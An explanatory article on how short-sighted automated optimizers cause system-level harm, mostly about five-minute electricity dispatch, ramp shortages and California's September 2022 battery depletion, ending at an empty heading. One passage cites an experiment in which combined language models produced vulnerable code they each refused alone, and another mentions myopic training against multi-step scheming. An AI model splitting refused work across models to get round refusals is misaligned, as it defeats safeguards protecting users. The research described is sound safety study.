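# System-level harms from collections of short-sighted automated optimizers

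## What a short-sighted optimizer is, and how several can cause harm together

Power grids and financial markets run largely on software that makes the same small decision over and over, each time picking whatever scores best in the next few minutes or seconds. A grid's dispatch software, for example, typically decides every five minutes how much power plants and batteries should produce. A battery on such a grid might hold 100 megawatt-hours at five in the afternoon and be able to release all of it in an hour. A gas plant could supply the next five minutes at 80 dollars per megawatt-hour, while the battery's energy is already paid for and costs almost nothing to use. Software that counts only the next five minutes will run the battery, which is the right choice by that measure because it saves the grid about 670 dollars. By six o'clock, after twelve such decisions, the grid has saved 8,000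 dollars and the battery is empty. At eight the sun is down, the cheapest supply left costs 900 dollars per megawatt-hour, and replacing the battery's 100 megawatt-hours costs 90,000 dollars.

The example's numbers are illustrative, but the problem occurs in practice. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024), in *Opinion on Order 831 Rules for Bidding above the Soft Offer Cap*, advised California's grid operator that its real-time software did not look far enough ahead to calculate what stored energy would be worth later, so batteries could discharge too early. The missing value is an opportunity cost, which is the value given up later by using a limited resource now. In the example, this cost is 900 dollars per megawatt-hour, but the five-minute calculation treats it as zero.

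### Myopia and the horizon

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has a compact way of writing this down. Call the current situation the state, *s*, and the choice the action, *a*. The reward *r(s,a)* is what the action brings in the current period. An ordinary optimizer picks the action that maximizes

*r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]*

Here *s′* is the state that the action leaves behind, *V(s′)* is the total reward expected from there on, *E* is an average over chance, and *γ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks future rewards. The second term is the continuation value. A myopic optimizer ignores it and maximizes *r(s,a)* alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI systems this way, describes this equivalently as a discount factor of zero or a horizon of one step, where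 the horizon is how far ahead an optimizer counts consequences. A myopic optimizer may still have a superb model of the world and compute *r(s,a)* without error.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its charge is low it can also recharge. Recharging earns no immediate reward, while waiting earns a little. A robot with a discount factor of zero ignores future rewards, so it never recharges, whatever the values of the other rewards, even though a full battery makes searching safe. The chapter also notes that if actions affect only the immediate reward, maximizing each reward separately maximizes the total as well.

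How short-sighted an optimizer is depends on where its discount factor *γ* falls between zero and one. A reward *k* periods away counts for *γ* to the power *k* of its full value. A common rule of thumb, which *POMRL* (2022) uses, puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − *γ*), which is one period at *γ* = 0, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. In the grid example, eight o'clock is 36 five-minute periods after five. At *γ* = 0.9, the 900 dollars at eight count for only about 20 at five, less than the 80 dollars to be saved immediately, so an optimizer with a ten-period horizon still empties the battery. It holds the energy back only if *γ* is above roughly 0.935.

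Giving an optimizer more foresight does not always bring its choice closer to the far-sighted one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small decision problem in which the best branch is the left one for very small and very large discount factors and the right one in between. The same thing can happen when an optimizer uses a window, counting payoffs in full for a fixed number of periods and ignoring everything after them. Suppose the left branch pays 2 now and 10 three periods later, and the right branch pays 5 in the next period. An optimizer with a one-period window chooses left, one with a two- or three-period window chooses right, and one with a four-period window chooses left again.

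Whether a window is short depends on how long the consequences last. Half an hour is long for a gas turbine that starts in ten minutes, but very short for a battery whose charge has to last until the evening.

### Ignoring the future and ignoring others

A different kind of narrowness often goes by the same name. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI alignment, has an example of each. In the first, an agent can press a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives no weight to the future presses it. In the second, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate, a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1, and both lose 1 if both defect. The essay predicts that Alice and Bob will defect because they are myopic, and a footnote bases this on the intuition that defection is the more myopic action.

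But every payoff in that game arrives at the same moment. In a single round, Alice still does best by defecting even with a discount factor of 0.99, because her objective leaves out Bob's payoff.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A central dispatch program minimizes the total cost of every plant on the grid, but it is still myopic if it looks only five minutes ahead. A battery owner who plans the whole evening to maximize her own revenue looks far enough ahead but ignores costs to others, which may or may not be a fault. Alice and Bob need a shared objective rather than a longer planning window, while the battery that was empty at six needed the longer window. The distinction is somewhat less sharp in repeated play, because a far-sighted player has to consider how the others will respond.

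Surveys of AI risk tend to treat interactions between agents separately from the delayed effects of their actions, so harm from many short-sighted optimizers does not fit neatly under either heading. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists the exhaustion of a resource through uncoordinated requests as a multi-agent hazard, and delayed side effects as a hazard of long-running tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, which do not include a short horizon.

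### Collections, local safety and system-level harm

A collection of optimizers can take two forms. One is many agents acting at once, like trading programs in a single market. The other is a single program that solves a new problem every period, where each solution limits the next.

*Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (Chen, Norambuena and Tong, 2026) describes the second form in full. In rolling-window dispatch, the grid operator minimizes cost over a window of *W* intervals, carries out only the first interval's instructions, and then solves again in the next interval with new forecasts. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, uses single-interval dispatch, where *W* = 1, while the California operator, CAISO, uses a larger *W*. The only constraint linking one solution to the next is each plant's ramp rate, the fastest it can change its output.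 A plant that runs at 100 megawatts and can change by 20 per interval must produce between 80 and 120 in the next interval, whatever the demand.

A single computer program can be considered a collection of optimizers. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats an agent at successive time steps as a series of separate agents that might bargain with one another. This is a fair description of a program with a one-period objective, because the five o'clock run's score doesn't improve if the eight o'clock run goes well.

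A component is locally safe if it meets every limit and test that applies to it alone. System-level harm is damage to the whole system that doesn't appear in any single component's score. The battery in the example stayed within its limits throughout, and each dispatch run, including the one at eight, found the lowest cost available from where it started. Saving the energy would have left the grid 82,000 dollars better off, but that figure doesn't appear in any run's results.

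The idea that safe parts can make an unsafe whole is old in engineering. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, likewise hold that a system can behave badly even when its components behave well, and that its behavior has to be judged against the purpose of the whole system. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show formally that AI agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They call an agent safe if it never runs a program from some dangerous class.

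When locally safe parts produce a system-level harm, short-sightedness is not necessarily the cause. Franco and Gershenson also cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who combined language models to complete tasks that each model refused alone. The combination produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, against 3% for the models in isolation. This result does not depend on how far ahead any of the models planned.

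There is also little research on the subject. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, observe that AI safety work has mostly dealt with individual systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of where AI safety and AI ethics engage each other, found six papers on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, and no theme had fewer.

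### Why engineers choose short windows

A short planning window is usually a reasonable choice, even though it looks like a mistake in the battery example, because looking further ahead takes more computing time and relies on less accurate forecasts. *HaM-World* (2026) measured both effects in a program that controls simulated machines by planning with a learned model. The study changed only the planning horizon and kept the model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computing time as at the program's usual 6, and performance was 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the tasks because prediction errors compound.

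An optimizer with a poor model can earn more long-run reward by planning less far ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, who bounded the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. In their experiments, intermediate discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose as the model improved.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, faced the same trade-off in practice. According to its *Summary of Multi-Interval Real Time Market (MIRTM) Feasibility Study* (2017), its dispatch software then ignored changes more than five minutes away. ERCOT simulated a 30-minute window because 15 minutes would have excluded many of the plants that need 10 to 30 minutes to respond, and 45 minutes or an hour would have added forecast error. On the days it studied, from 2015 and 2016, the longer window saved little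 on average, while the software changes would have cost 20 to 25 million dollars, so ERCOT did not go ahead. The result is weaker evidence against foresight than it looks, because conditions on those days gave the grid little need for the slower plants, and ERCOT cautioned that a different mix of plants could change the answer. Texas's independent market monitor has since recommended reviving the design, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Monitor Recommends New Market Design in Report*.

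Short windows also keep prices simple. With single-interval dispatch, one price per location gives every plant a reason to follow its instructions and, in a competitive market, to bid its true cost. Guo, Chen and Tong (2019), in *Pricing Multi-Interval Dispatch under Uncertainty Part I*, prove that rolling-window dispatch does not preserve these incentives. Suppose the operator tells a plant to hold back now so that it can ramp up later. The plant gives up income expecting a high price later, but the forecast changes and the price stays low. Under mild conditions no uniform price can prevent this, so the operator has to make side payments to particular plants. The benefit of a longer window is also not guaranteed. Chen and colleagues find that it beats a single interval when forecasts are accurate and ramping capacity is tight, but that its advantage shrinks when forecast errors are large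 and ramping needs are moderate.

Another reason some AI safety researchers want short-sighted systems is that a system that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to carry out a multi-step scheme to get them. Farquhar and colleagues base a training method on this idea, although training on immediate reward alone may not produce a model that optimizes only for the immediate step.

### Three questions for any failure

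Blaming a failure on short-sightedness requires knowing what carried over from one period to the next, which optimizers ignored it, and whether a longer planning horizon would have helped.

Events in California from February 15 to 18, 2021, show why all three questions matter. Expensive natural gas kept electricity prices high, and batteries that the grid was relying on ran low. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Storage Enhancements Issue Paper* (2021) traces the shortfall to several causes. The real-time software skipped some midday charging that the previous day's schedule had called for, because the charging looked unprofitable within its short window. On February 17 it also shifted some output earlier, to the early evening, which left less for the hours after. The department attributes both largely to the short look-ahead. Stored energy carried over to later hours,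 the software ignored its value in those hours, and a longer view would probably have helped, since the day-ahead market, which plans the whole day at once, had scheduled the charging.

The remaining cause, which a longer window would not have fixed, was that some day-ahead schedules assumed batteries would start the day with much more charge than they did. Owners had little reason to estimate cautiously, because the market's rules covered their losses when the energy was missing.

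## Ramp shortages in five-minute electricity dispatch

The five-minute decisions about how much each power plant should produce come from a procedure called economic dispatch. The operator first forecasts net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output, because the other plants have to supply whatever remains. A program then looks for the cheapest combination of outputs that meets the forecast. If plant *i* charges *cᵢ* dollars per megawatt-hour and produces *gᵢ(t)* in period *t*, the program minimizes the total cost

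*c₁g₁(t) + c₂g₂(t) + …*

over all the plants. The outputs must add up to net load, and no plant may exceed its capacity. Each plant must also stay within its ramp limit *rᵢ*, so that *|gᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t−1)| ≤ rᵢ*. The operator sends out the resulting instructions and repeats the calculation for the next period with a new forecast. In California the program runs seven and a half minutes before the period it schedules, according to CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Implement Flexible Ramping Product* (2016).

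A program that solves one period at a time obeys the ramp limit it inherits from the previous period, but its objective contains nothing about the limit it is creating for the next one. (Batteries also tie periods together, through their stored energy, which matters over hours.)

This mattered less when net load changed slowly. Around sunset, solar output falls while people come home and turn things on. If demand rises by 60 megawatts in five minutes and solar output falls by 110, the other plants have to add 170 megawatts, almost three times the rise in demand. *Flexible Ramping Products Incorporating FMM and EIM* (Xu and Tretheway, 2014), a design proposal for CAISO, projected that in April 2020 wind and solar could triple the five-minute changes in net load between five and seven in the evening.

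### Two plants and a 40-megawatt shortage

Xu and Tretheway explained the problem with an example that later papers have reused. Plant A charges 25 dollars per megawatt-hour and plant B charges 30. Each can produce up to 500 megawatts. A can reach any output in its range within five minutes, while B starts at zero and can change its output by only 50 megawatts in that time. Net load is 420 megawatts now and will be 590 in five minutes.

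| Method | Now (420 MW) | Five minutes later (590 MW) | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period at a time | A 420, B 0 | A 500, B 50 | 40 MW |
| Looking one period ahead | A 380, B 40 | A 500, B 90 | None |

A program that optimizes one period at a time leaves B off, because A is cheaper and can meet the whole load. Five minutes later, A reaches its maximum and B increases its output as fast as it can, but together they produce only 550 megawatts. The grid is 40 megawatts short while 450 megawatts of B's capacity is idle, even though each run of the program found the best solution available to it.

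Looking ahead costs little here. Running B instead of A for 40 megawatts costs an extra 5 dollars per megawatt-hour, or about 17 dollars over five minutes. A 40-megawatt shortage lasting five minutes costs 3,333 dollars at the penalty of 1,000 dollars per megawatt-hour that CAISO's software then applied. Avoiding the shortage also means paying B about 100 dollars for the extra energy it produces in the second period, so the net saving is roughly 3,200 dollars. On these numbers, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of the jump in net load is at least about one in 190.

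The 1,000 dollars is an administrative price, and a shortage like this one rarely cuts anyone's power. According to CAISO, the grid first draws on regulation, which is supposed to handle deviations within the five minutes. Regulation comes from plants that the operator pays to adjust their output automatically. If it runs out, power flows in from neighboring grids, which can put the operator in breach of reliability standards. The immediate harm is that the grid is less protected against other surprises and prices jump to the penalty level.

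### Why the second-period price becomes 35 dollars

The price of electricity in a dispatch run is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. In the first period of the look-ahead plan, an extra megawatt comes from A, so the price is 25 dollars. In the second period A is already at its maximum, so the extra megawatt must come from B. But B can reach 91 megawatts only if it was producing 41 five minutes earlier, which means producing one megawatt less from A in the first period. The second-period price is therefore 30 dollars for B's extra output in that period, plus 30 for its extra output in the first, minus the 25 saved on A, or 35 dollars.

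At these prices, B loses about 17 dollars in the first period, when it sells power at 25 that costs 30 to produce, and earns 37.50 dollars in the second. It therefore makes a net profit over the two periods by following instructions.

But B almost never gets the 35 dollars. Under rolling-window dispatch, the operator solves again before the second period, and the new run leaves out the cost of B's earlier output because that output is already in the past. In Xu and Tretheway's analysis, if net load turns out to be 589.99 megawatts, B can supply one more unit and the price is 30 dollars. If it is 590.01, the grid is short by a hundredth of a megawatt and the price is 1,000. The price could be 35 only at exactly 590, and even then it could be anything between 30 and 1,000, depending on the solver. So a look-ahead program can choose the right outputs and still produce prices that don't reflect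 the loss a plant took earlier.

An ordinary forecast error can make B lose money. In a version by Guo and colleagues, the operator expects net load of 600 megawatts in the second period and has B produce 50 in the first. Net load turns out to be 590, the second-period price is 30, and B never recovers its loss of about 21 dollars over five minutes.

Companies can abuse the side payments that cover such losses. Chen and colleagues note that in 2013 the federal energy regulator approved a settlement with a J.P. Morgan subsidiary over allegations that it had used manipulative bids to collect these payments in California and the Midwest. Under one of the bidding strategies, the payments made up about 53% of what its plants received from CAISO.

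### Making a one-period program pay for future ramp

CAISO and MISO both introduced another remedy in 2016, a flexible ramping product. The cost calculation still focuses on the current period, but the plants together must also be able to raise or lower their output by a set amount soon afterwards. A plant that holds back output to provide this room receives a payment.

In the two-plant example the requirement is 170 megawatts. With A at 420 and B at zero, A can rise by 80 and B by 50, for a total of 130. The cheapest way to get the other 40 is to lower A to 380 and raise B to 40, as the look-ahead program did. The requirement also lets B cover its costs. An extra megawatt of load now has to come from B, because raising A would use up capacity reserved for ramping, so the energy price is 30 dollars. The ramp price is 5 dollars, the profit A gives up on each megawatt it holds back.

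The optimizer is still myopic. The operator estimates how much flexibility the next period will need and adds that estimate to the current period's problem as a substitute for the missing continuation value.

California's grid operator, CAISO, adopted the ramping product because it still ran short of ramp despite having had look-ahead dispatch since 2009, which suggests that short-sightedness was not the only cause. CAISO explained that its program scheduled only enough ramp to meet the forecast net load, with no margin for error. In the example, the look-ahead plan can reach at most 590 megawatts, so a net load of 600 leaves the grid 10 megawatts short. A longer look-ahead window would not have prevented that shortage. The ramping product therefore covers the forecast change plus a margin based on past forecast errors, and CAISO buys the margin only while it costs less than the shortages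 it is expected to prevent.

MISO, with its single-interval dispatch, relies on the product, which covers ten minutes, to prepare for known changes as well as unexpected ones.

### How much looking ahead saves

Three papers from 2026 use simulations to compare the approaches. Chen and colleagues took 100 days each of quarter-hourly net load from California and Texas, scaled them to the same range, and served them with three 500-megawatt plants charging 25, 30 and 50 dollars. They tested two programs, one covering a single period and the other covering an hour ahead, under ten settings of the plants' ramp limits. Both programs had a ramp requirement, so the results show what foresight adds to a short-sighted program that already has one. The results probably understate what foresight would add to a program without a ramp requirement.

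In the six settings with the fastest plants, the two programs cost almost the same. Looking ahead saved money mainly in the two tightest settings, where it reduced penalties for shortages. In another test, on simulated days, it saved $17,200 to $20,400 a day when the three plants could change their combined output by only 50 megawatts per quarter-hour. The savings fell below $1,300 a day at 115 megawatts and almost to zero at 225. Costs were also higher with the California data than with the Texas data, because California's morning and evening ramps are steeper.

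This test gives little support to the claim by Chen and colleagues that poor forecasts shrink the advantage of looking ahead. Doubling the typical size of the random errors raised the saving from about $19,300 to $20,400 a day in the tightest setting, and from about $260 to $1,270 a day in the 115-megawatt setting. Errors with a higher chance of extreme values gave similar results. The plants' speed affected the saving far more than the quality of the forecast did.

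Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Assessment of Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch and Ramp Products for Grid Flexibility*, asked whether a ramping product can replace look-ahead dispatch altogether. They proved that it can allow exactly the same choices in a single run if it has a separate requirement for every length of time up to the end of the window, plus extra conditions that keep those requirements consistent. This equivalence does not hold over successive runs, because look-ahead dispatch minimizes cost over the whole window, while dispatch with a ramping product minimizes only the first period's cost. The two therefore leave the plants at different outputs for the start of the next run.

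Real products also cover fewer lengths of time. Suppose net load jumps by 80 megawatts in five minutes and then falls by 40 in the next five. A ten-minute requirement based on the forecast change is only 40 megawatts, which may leave the plants unable to follow the jump. In one of Zhang and colleagues' two-plant tests, a ten-minute product alone led to a similar shortage, and adding a five-minute product removed it.

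They then simulated ten plants over a day with net load shaped like MISO's projection for August 2032, setting ramp limits below realistic values to make the effect more visible. The table shows the demand each method failed to serve, in megawatt-hours.

| Peak net load | Look-ahead, 10 min | Ramp product, 10 min | Look-ahead, 60 min | Ramp product, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,286 MW | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.26 |
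| 2,332 MW | 5.03 | 4.83 | 2.71 | 5.39 |
| 2,377 MW | 18.92 | 18.23 | 11.45 | 14.84 |
| 2,561 MW | 201.08 | 214.62 | 165.14 | 180.46 |

With ten minutes of warning, the ramping product did slightly better than look-ahead dispatch except at the highest load. With an hour, look-ahead dispatch did better at every load in the table. At the two lowest loads shown, the 60-minute ramping product left more demand unserved than the 10-minute one. At the highest load, where the peak equals the plants' total capacity, even an hour of perfect foresight removed less than a fifth of the shortage that remained with ten minutes. Judging by planning up to an hour ahead, most of that shortage came from having too little fast capacity for the load.

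All of those runs assumed perfect forecasts. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (Looney, Zhang and Xie, 2026) tested imperfect forecasts, but it measured payments to plants instead of shortages. Its measure is the extra profit a plant could have made by choosing its own output at the same prices. A plant with a large loss has a reason to ignore the operator's instructions, so these losses matter for reliability.

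With perfect forecasts and very tight ramps, the ten plants lost 8,433 dollars over a day under ramping products and 2,483 dollars under look-ahead dispatch. Two plants bore 90% of the loss under ramping products. One of them ended the day with a net loss of about 1,960 dollars, although it could have made a profit at the same prices.

Look-ahead dispatch lost its advantage over the ramping product as forecast errors grew. In a larger system with 93 plants, its median advantage was about $15,400 with no error and $12,200 with 1% errors, but it was worse by $10,800 at 3% and by $48,200 at 5%. The ranking in the ten-plant system also reversed between 1% and 3%. Looney and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much each method relies on forecasts. Look-ahead dispatch used an hour of forecasts, with errors that grew over the first part of the hour and persisted from run to run. The ramping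 product used the actual net load and a single ten-minute forecast. They caution that the reversal comes from one simple model of forecast error and may not hold for other designs.

The two results on forecast errors are compatible. Looking ahead can keep the grid's total operating cost down while the errors shift more of the burden onto particular plants. Operators then have to either compensate those plants or rely on them to follow instructions that lose them money.

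### Phantom ramp and manual corrections in California

The main simulations in all three papers omit transmission network limits, which were one of the main reasons that ramping products failed in California.

CAISO's first attempt, in December 2011, had a simpler fault. It added an upward ramp requirement to the programs that schedule imports and start up plants, but not to the five-minute dispatch. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2020), in *Opinion on Flexible Ramping Product Refinements*, call the result "phantom ramp". The earlier program would schedule a cheap plant below its maximum to leave room for ramping up, but the five-minute program would not hold it there. In the two-plant example, the earlier program might put A at 380 and B at 40 to guard against a jump that isn't in the forecast. If the five-minute program's forecast shows steady net load, it moves A back to 420 because that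 is cheaper. This removes 40 of the 170 megawatts of ramp that the earlier program had scheduled. Each program met its own requirements, and the shortage could arise only from the mismatch between them.

The full product, which CAISO launched on November 1, 2016, added the requirement to the five-minute dispatch. The price of ramp there settled at zero almost immediately, which means that the requirement had no effect on what any plant produced. CAISO had created the product because the grid did not always have enough ramp without it, so Bushnell and colleagues concluded that the design had to be at fault. They listed several errors. CAISO had miscalculated the targets until early 2018. The software also counted customers who had agreed to reduce their consumption on request, most of whom could not respond within five minutes. In one interval, these customers accounted for 75 megawatts of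 supposed ramp.

The transmission problem was harder to fix. When a power line is full, the operator has to limit the output of the plants behind it. Those plants then have plenty of unused capacity, and because electricity is cheap on their side of the line, they lose little profit by being held back. A program that does not account for the line will choose them first to provide ramp, so the operator pays for ramp that the full line keeps from being delivered.

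CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Refine Flexible Ramping Product* (2022) gives two examples from June 2019 of ramping capacity that could not be delivered. On June 25, between 7 and 8 p.m., the western real-time market that CAISO runs with neighboring grids had a ramp requirement of 1,032 megawatts. Outages and unexpected changes in wind and solar output left the five-minute dispatch short by about 936 megawatts. The available ramping capacity should have covered this shortage, but slightly over 400 megawatts of it could not reach the area that needed it. On June 12, at about 5:30, 585 of the 1,025 megawatts bought in the market were undeliverable, 510 of them because of congestion.

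Before the June 25 shortfall, the software had set aside roughly the right amount of ramp for the future, but much of it was in the wrong place. Short-sightedness therefore explains little of the shortfall.

MISO's ramp product had a similar problem. Yurdakul, Ela and Billimoria (2024), in *Flexible Ramping Product Procurement in Day-Ahead Markets*, report that its price for upward ramp was zero in 93% of dispatch intervals between April 2017 and April 2018, including some when the system badly needed ramp. They also note that the ramp products hardly reduced operators' manual interventions, and that interventions had increased in California.

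The most common correction in California was to enter a demand forecast higher than anyone expected. The scheduling programs then scheduled more imports and started more plants, which left spare capacity for the five-minute dispatch. Bushnell and colleagues considered such corrections at least partly necessary while the product wasn't working, but saw several drawbacks. Operators had no way to tune the amount and tended to buy too much. They also bought energy when they needed only the ability to produce it, and had to sell the surplus back if the ramp wasn't needed. Extra imports in the hourly schedule could lower prices in the next market and drive other imports away, undoing part of the correction. And if operators raised the forecast for the fifteen-minute market but not for the five-minute dispatch, they created phantom ramp again.

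In August 2022 CAISO asked its regulator for permission to check, before paying for ramp, whether the network could deliver it, and planned to begin that November. The check covers only a few scenarios of how net load might rise or fall, because testing every possibility would slow the dispatch program and force it to use older forecasts. According to Yurdakul and colleagues, CAISO expected the change to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

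CAISO's market monitors argued that the product's horizon was too short. Its margin allowed for changes in the forecast over about 40 minutes, but the expected net load can shift by much more over several hours, and some plants need that long to start. Bushnell and colleagues replied that the programs update their forecasts with every run, so they can respond to a gradual shift by starting more plants as it appears. This works as long as enough plants can still start in time.

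## Batteries emptied before the evening peak: California, September 2022

On September 6, 2022, during a ten-day heat wave, California's batteries released much of their energy in the early afternoon, and a few hours later the state came close to rotating blackouts. A gas plant running too low at five o'clock can often raise its output by six, but a battery that discharges too early takes longer to recover.

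Battery capacity on CAISO's system grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 5,000 in May 2023, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Special Report on Battery Storage* (2023), and most batteries could run at full output for four hours. Utility Dive reported that 60 storage plants took part in the market during the heat wave, with more than 4,000 megawatts of capacity and 15,000 megawatt-hours of storage. They normally charged around midday, when solar power was cheap, and began discharging at about 6 p.m.

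### The afternoon and evening of September 6

Wind output was low that morning. At 10:09 a.m., CAISO declared an energy emergency that would begin at 4 p.m., according to *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022) by Cal Advocates, the state office that represents utility customers.

At 1:15 p.m. the batteries were producing very little. Bushnell and colleagues use five-minute data to show that output began to climb at 1:30 and passed 1,000 megawatts before prices reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Between 3:00 and 4:00 it was at least 1,500 megawatts. Operators started overriding the software at about 3:30, and shortly after 5:00 output was close to zero. The overrides account for only about 350 megawatts of that drop. Some batteries may have run out, and others may have been charging to meet reserve obligations.

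Demand peaked at 4:55 p.m. CAISO put the peak at 52,061 megawatts, while its published interval data show 51,426. Both figures exceed the previous record of 50,270, set in 2006. Around the same time, the price in northern California reached $2,106. At 5:17 CAISO declared a stage 3 emergency, the last stage before rotating outages, and at 5:45 the state texted mobile phones asking people to turn off whatever they could. Demand fell by 2,385 megawatts in 20 minutes, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance*. A municipal power agency misread the stage 3 alert as an order to cut power, and six cities disconnected customers using 46 megawatts.

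Net load peaked at 6:55 p.m., two hours after demand, because solar output was falling. Battery output peaked at 2,839 megawatts that evening, 520 less than the day before. At 6:00, the batteries held 2,000 to 3,000 megawatt-hours less than at the same time on September 5 or 7. Bushnell and colleagues conclude that the early discharge left CAISO unable to meet its reserve requirement with the supply it had. CAISO had to have utilities prepare to disconnect up to 800 megawatts of customers, which allowed it to use some of its reserves to serve demand. It ended the stage 3 emergency at 8:00 without ordering any outages.

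### A window that could not reach the evening

In *September Heatwave Analysis*, CAISO's director of market analysis, Bautista Alderete (2022), reported that high prices had depleted the batteries too early in the day. Bautista Alderete (2023) showed in *Performance of Batteries in CAISO During the 2022 Heat Wave* that discharging looked profitable in every interval in the five-minute program's window, and that the window was too short for the program to save energy for later. CAISO uses rolling-window dispatch, so the program planned ahead, but not as far as the evening.

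The window is 50 minutes according to the slides and 65 minutes, or "up to" 13 five-minute intervals, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring. "Up to" suggests that some runs cover less than 65 minutes, but neither document explains the difference. The difference matters little here because both windows were far too short to reach the peak in net load, which was almost five and a half hours away when the batteries began discharging at 1:30 p.m.

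An example with invented prices shows why a window of about an hour fails for a four-hour battery. The battery can produce 100 megawatts and is full at 16:00, with 400 megawatt-hours stored. The price is 1,100 dollars per megawatt-hour until 18:00 and 1,900 dollars from 18:00 to 22:00. The owner offers the energy at 1,000 dollars per megawatt-hour.

In 65 minutes the battery can release at most 100 × 65/60, or about 108 megawatt-hours. As long as it holds more than that, it can run at full output for the whole window, so discharging now doesn't reduce what it can deliver later in the window. The program therefore discharges the battery whenever the price is above 1,000 dollars.

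| Time | Stored energy | Most the window can use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 400 MWh | 108 MWh | $1,100 |
| 17:00 | 300 MWh | 108 MWh | $1,100 |
| 18:00 | 200 MWh | 108 MWh | $1,900 |
| 18:55 | 108 MWh | 108 MWh | $1,900 |
| 20:00 | 0 | 0 | $1,900 |

The battery is empty at 20:00 and has earned $600,000. If it had started discharging at 18:00, it would have earned $760,000 and covered the whole peak.

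From 17:00 onward, the window includes some of the 1,900-dollar prices, but the program still discharges because the battery has enough energy for both the current interval and those. The program saves energy only when its window contains more profitable hours than the battery can serve. A two-hour window would do no better in this example, because the battery holds more than 200 megawatt-hours until 18:00. A six-hour window would save all of the battery's energy.

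Cal Advocates had suggested the short look-ahead window as an explanation within weeks of the event. It pointed out that the batteries stopped discharging at about the time an hour's look-ahead would have begun to include the peak. This is weak evidence, because operators were also overriding the software by then. Bautista Alderete's slides are stronger evidence, because they show what period individual dispatch runs covered.

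But the window was just as short on September 5, when prices did not jump early in the afternoon and the batteries stayed full until the evening. Bushnell and colleagues trace part of the jump on September 6 to imports. Transfers from neighboring grids in the western real-time market fell from 2,672 megawatts at 12:10 p.m. to 912 at 2:50 p.m. The fifteen-minute market had scheduled 3,323 megawatts for 2:50, about 2,400 more than the five-minute dispatch had available.

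It is also unclear what could have replaced the batteries in the afternoon. Bloomberg's *California's Battery Problems Heighten Threat of Power Outages* reported that there was still plenty of solar power and other supply. Bushnell and colleagues were less sure, because full transmission lines may have kept much of the West's unused supply from reaching California. If California had no other supply at two o'clock, saving the batteries would have brought the emergency forward instead of preventing it.

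### Bid caps, regulation and a software fault

Battery owners can partly make up for a short window through their bids. A bid is the lowest price at which an owner will sell, so an owner who expects 1,900 dollars in the evening can bid 1,500 in the afternoon. In the example, that bid would keep the battery full until 18:00. It includes the opportunity cost that the program cannot calculate.

On September 6, the rules limited how high batteries could bid. CAISO had raised its cap on some bids from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars because power was expensive across the West, but batteries could not use the higher cap. A plant had to prove its costs to bid more than 1,000 dollars, and CAISO had no procedure for verifying a battery's opportunity cost. The cap also made the software use resources in the wrong order. It would empty every available battery before calling on customers who had agreed to cut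 their consumption in an emergency, because those customers' offers could be 1,900 dollars or more.

Accounts differ on how much the cap mattered. A battery executive told Bloomberg that once prices rose above the cap, owners had no way to signal that they wanted to wait, and the market monitor considers the cap part of the explanation. Bushnell and colleagues estimate that a higher cap would have affected only a few hundred megawatts, because most batteries were bidding well below 1,000 dollars. They put more weight on the delay in changing bids, which owners must submit at least 75 minutes before the hour begins. An owner who noticed the surge immediately and raised the bid by 1:45 would have had to wait until 3:00 for the change to take effect. An owner who missed that deadline had until 2:45 to change the bid for the hour beginning at 4:00. Cal Advocates thought that owners should have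 raised their bids in advance, because high evening prices were predictable.

Two other problems were unrelated to how far ahead the program planned. First, many batteries were also providing regulation, which meant adjusting their output automatically, and this used up stored energy faster than the dispatch software projected. During the evening hours of the heat wave, batteries were scheduled to provide about twice as much upward regulation as their 2022 average. Second, a software fault blocked batteries from bidding more than 150 dollars to charge. When prices were above that level, some batteries could not charge even though their owners were willing to pay, and operators had to manually order them to charge.

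None of these analyses shows how much of the missing energy was due to each cause. The software left the evening out of its 1:30 decisions because its window was too short, and the bidding rules prevented owners from correcting this in time. Regulation and the charging fault could have left the batteries low even if the software had planned for the whole day.

### Four ways to save energy for later

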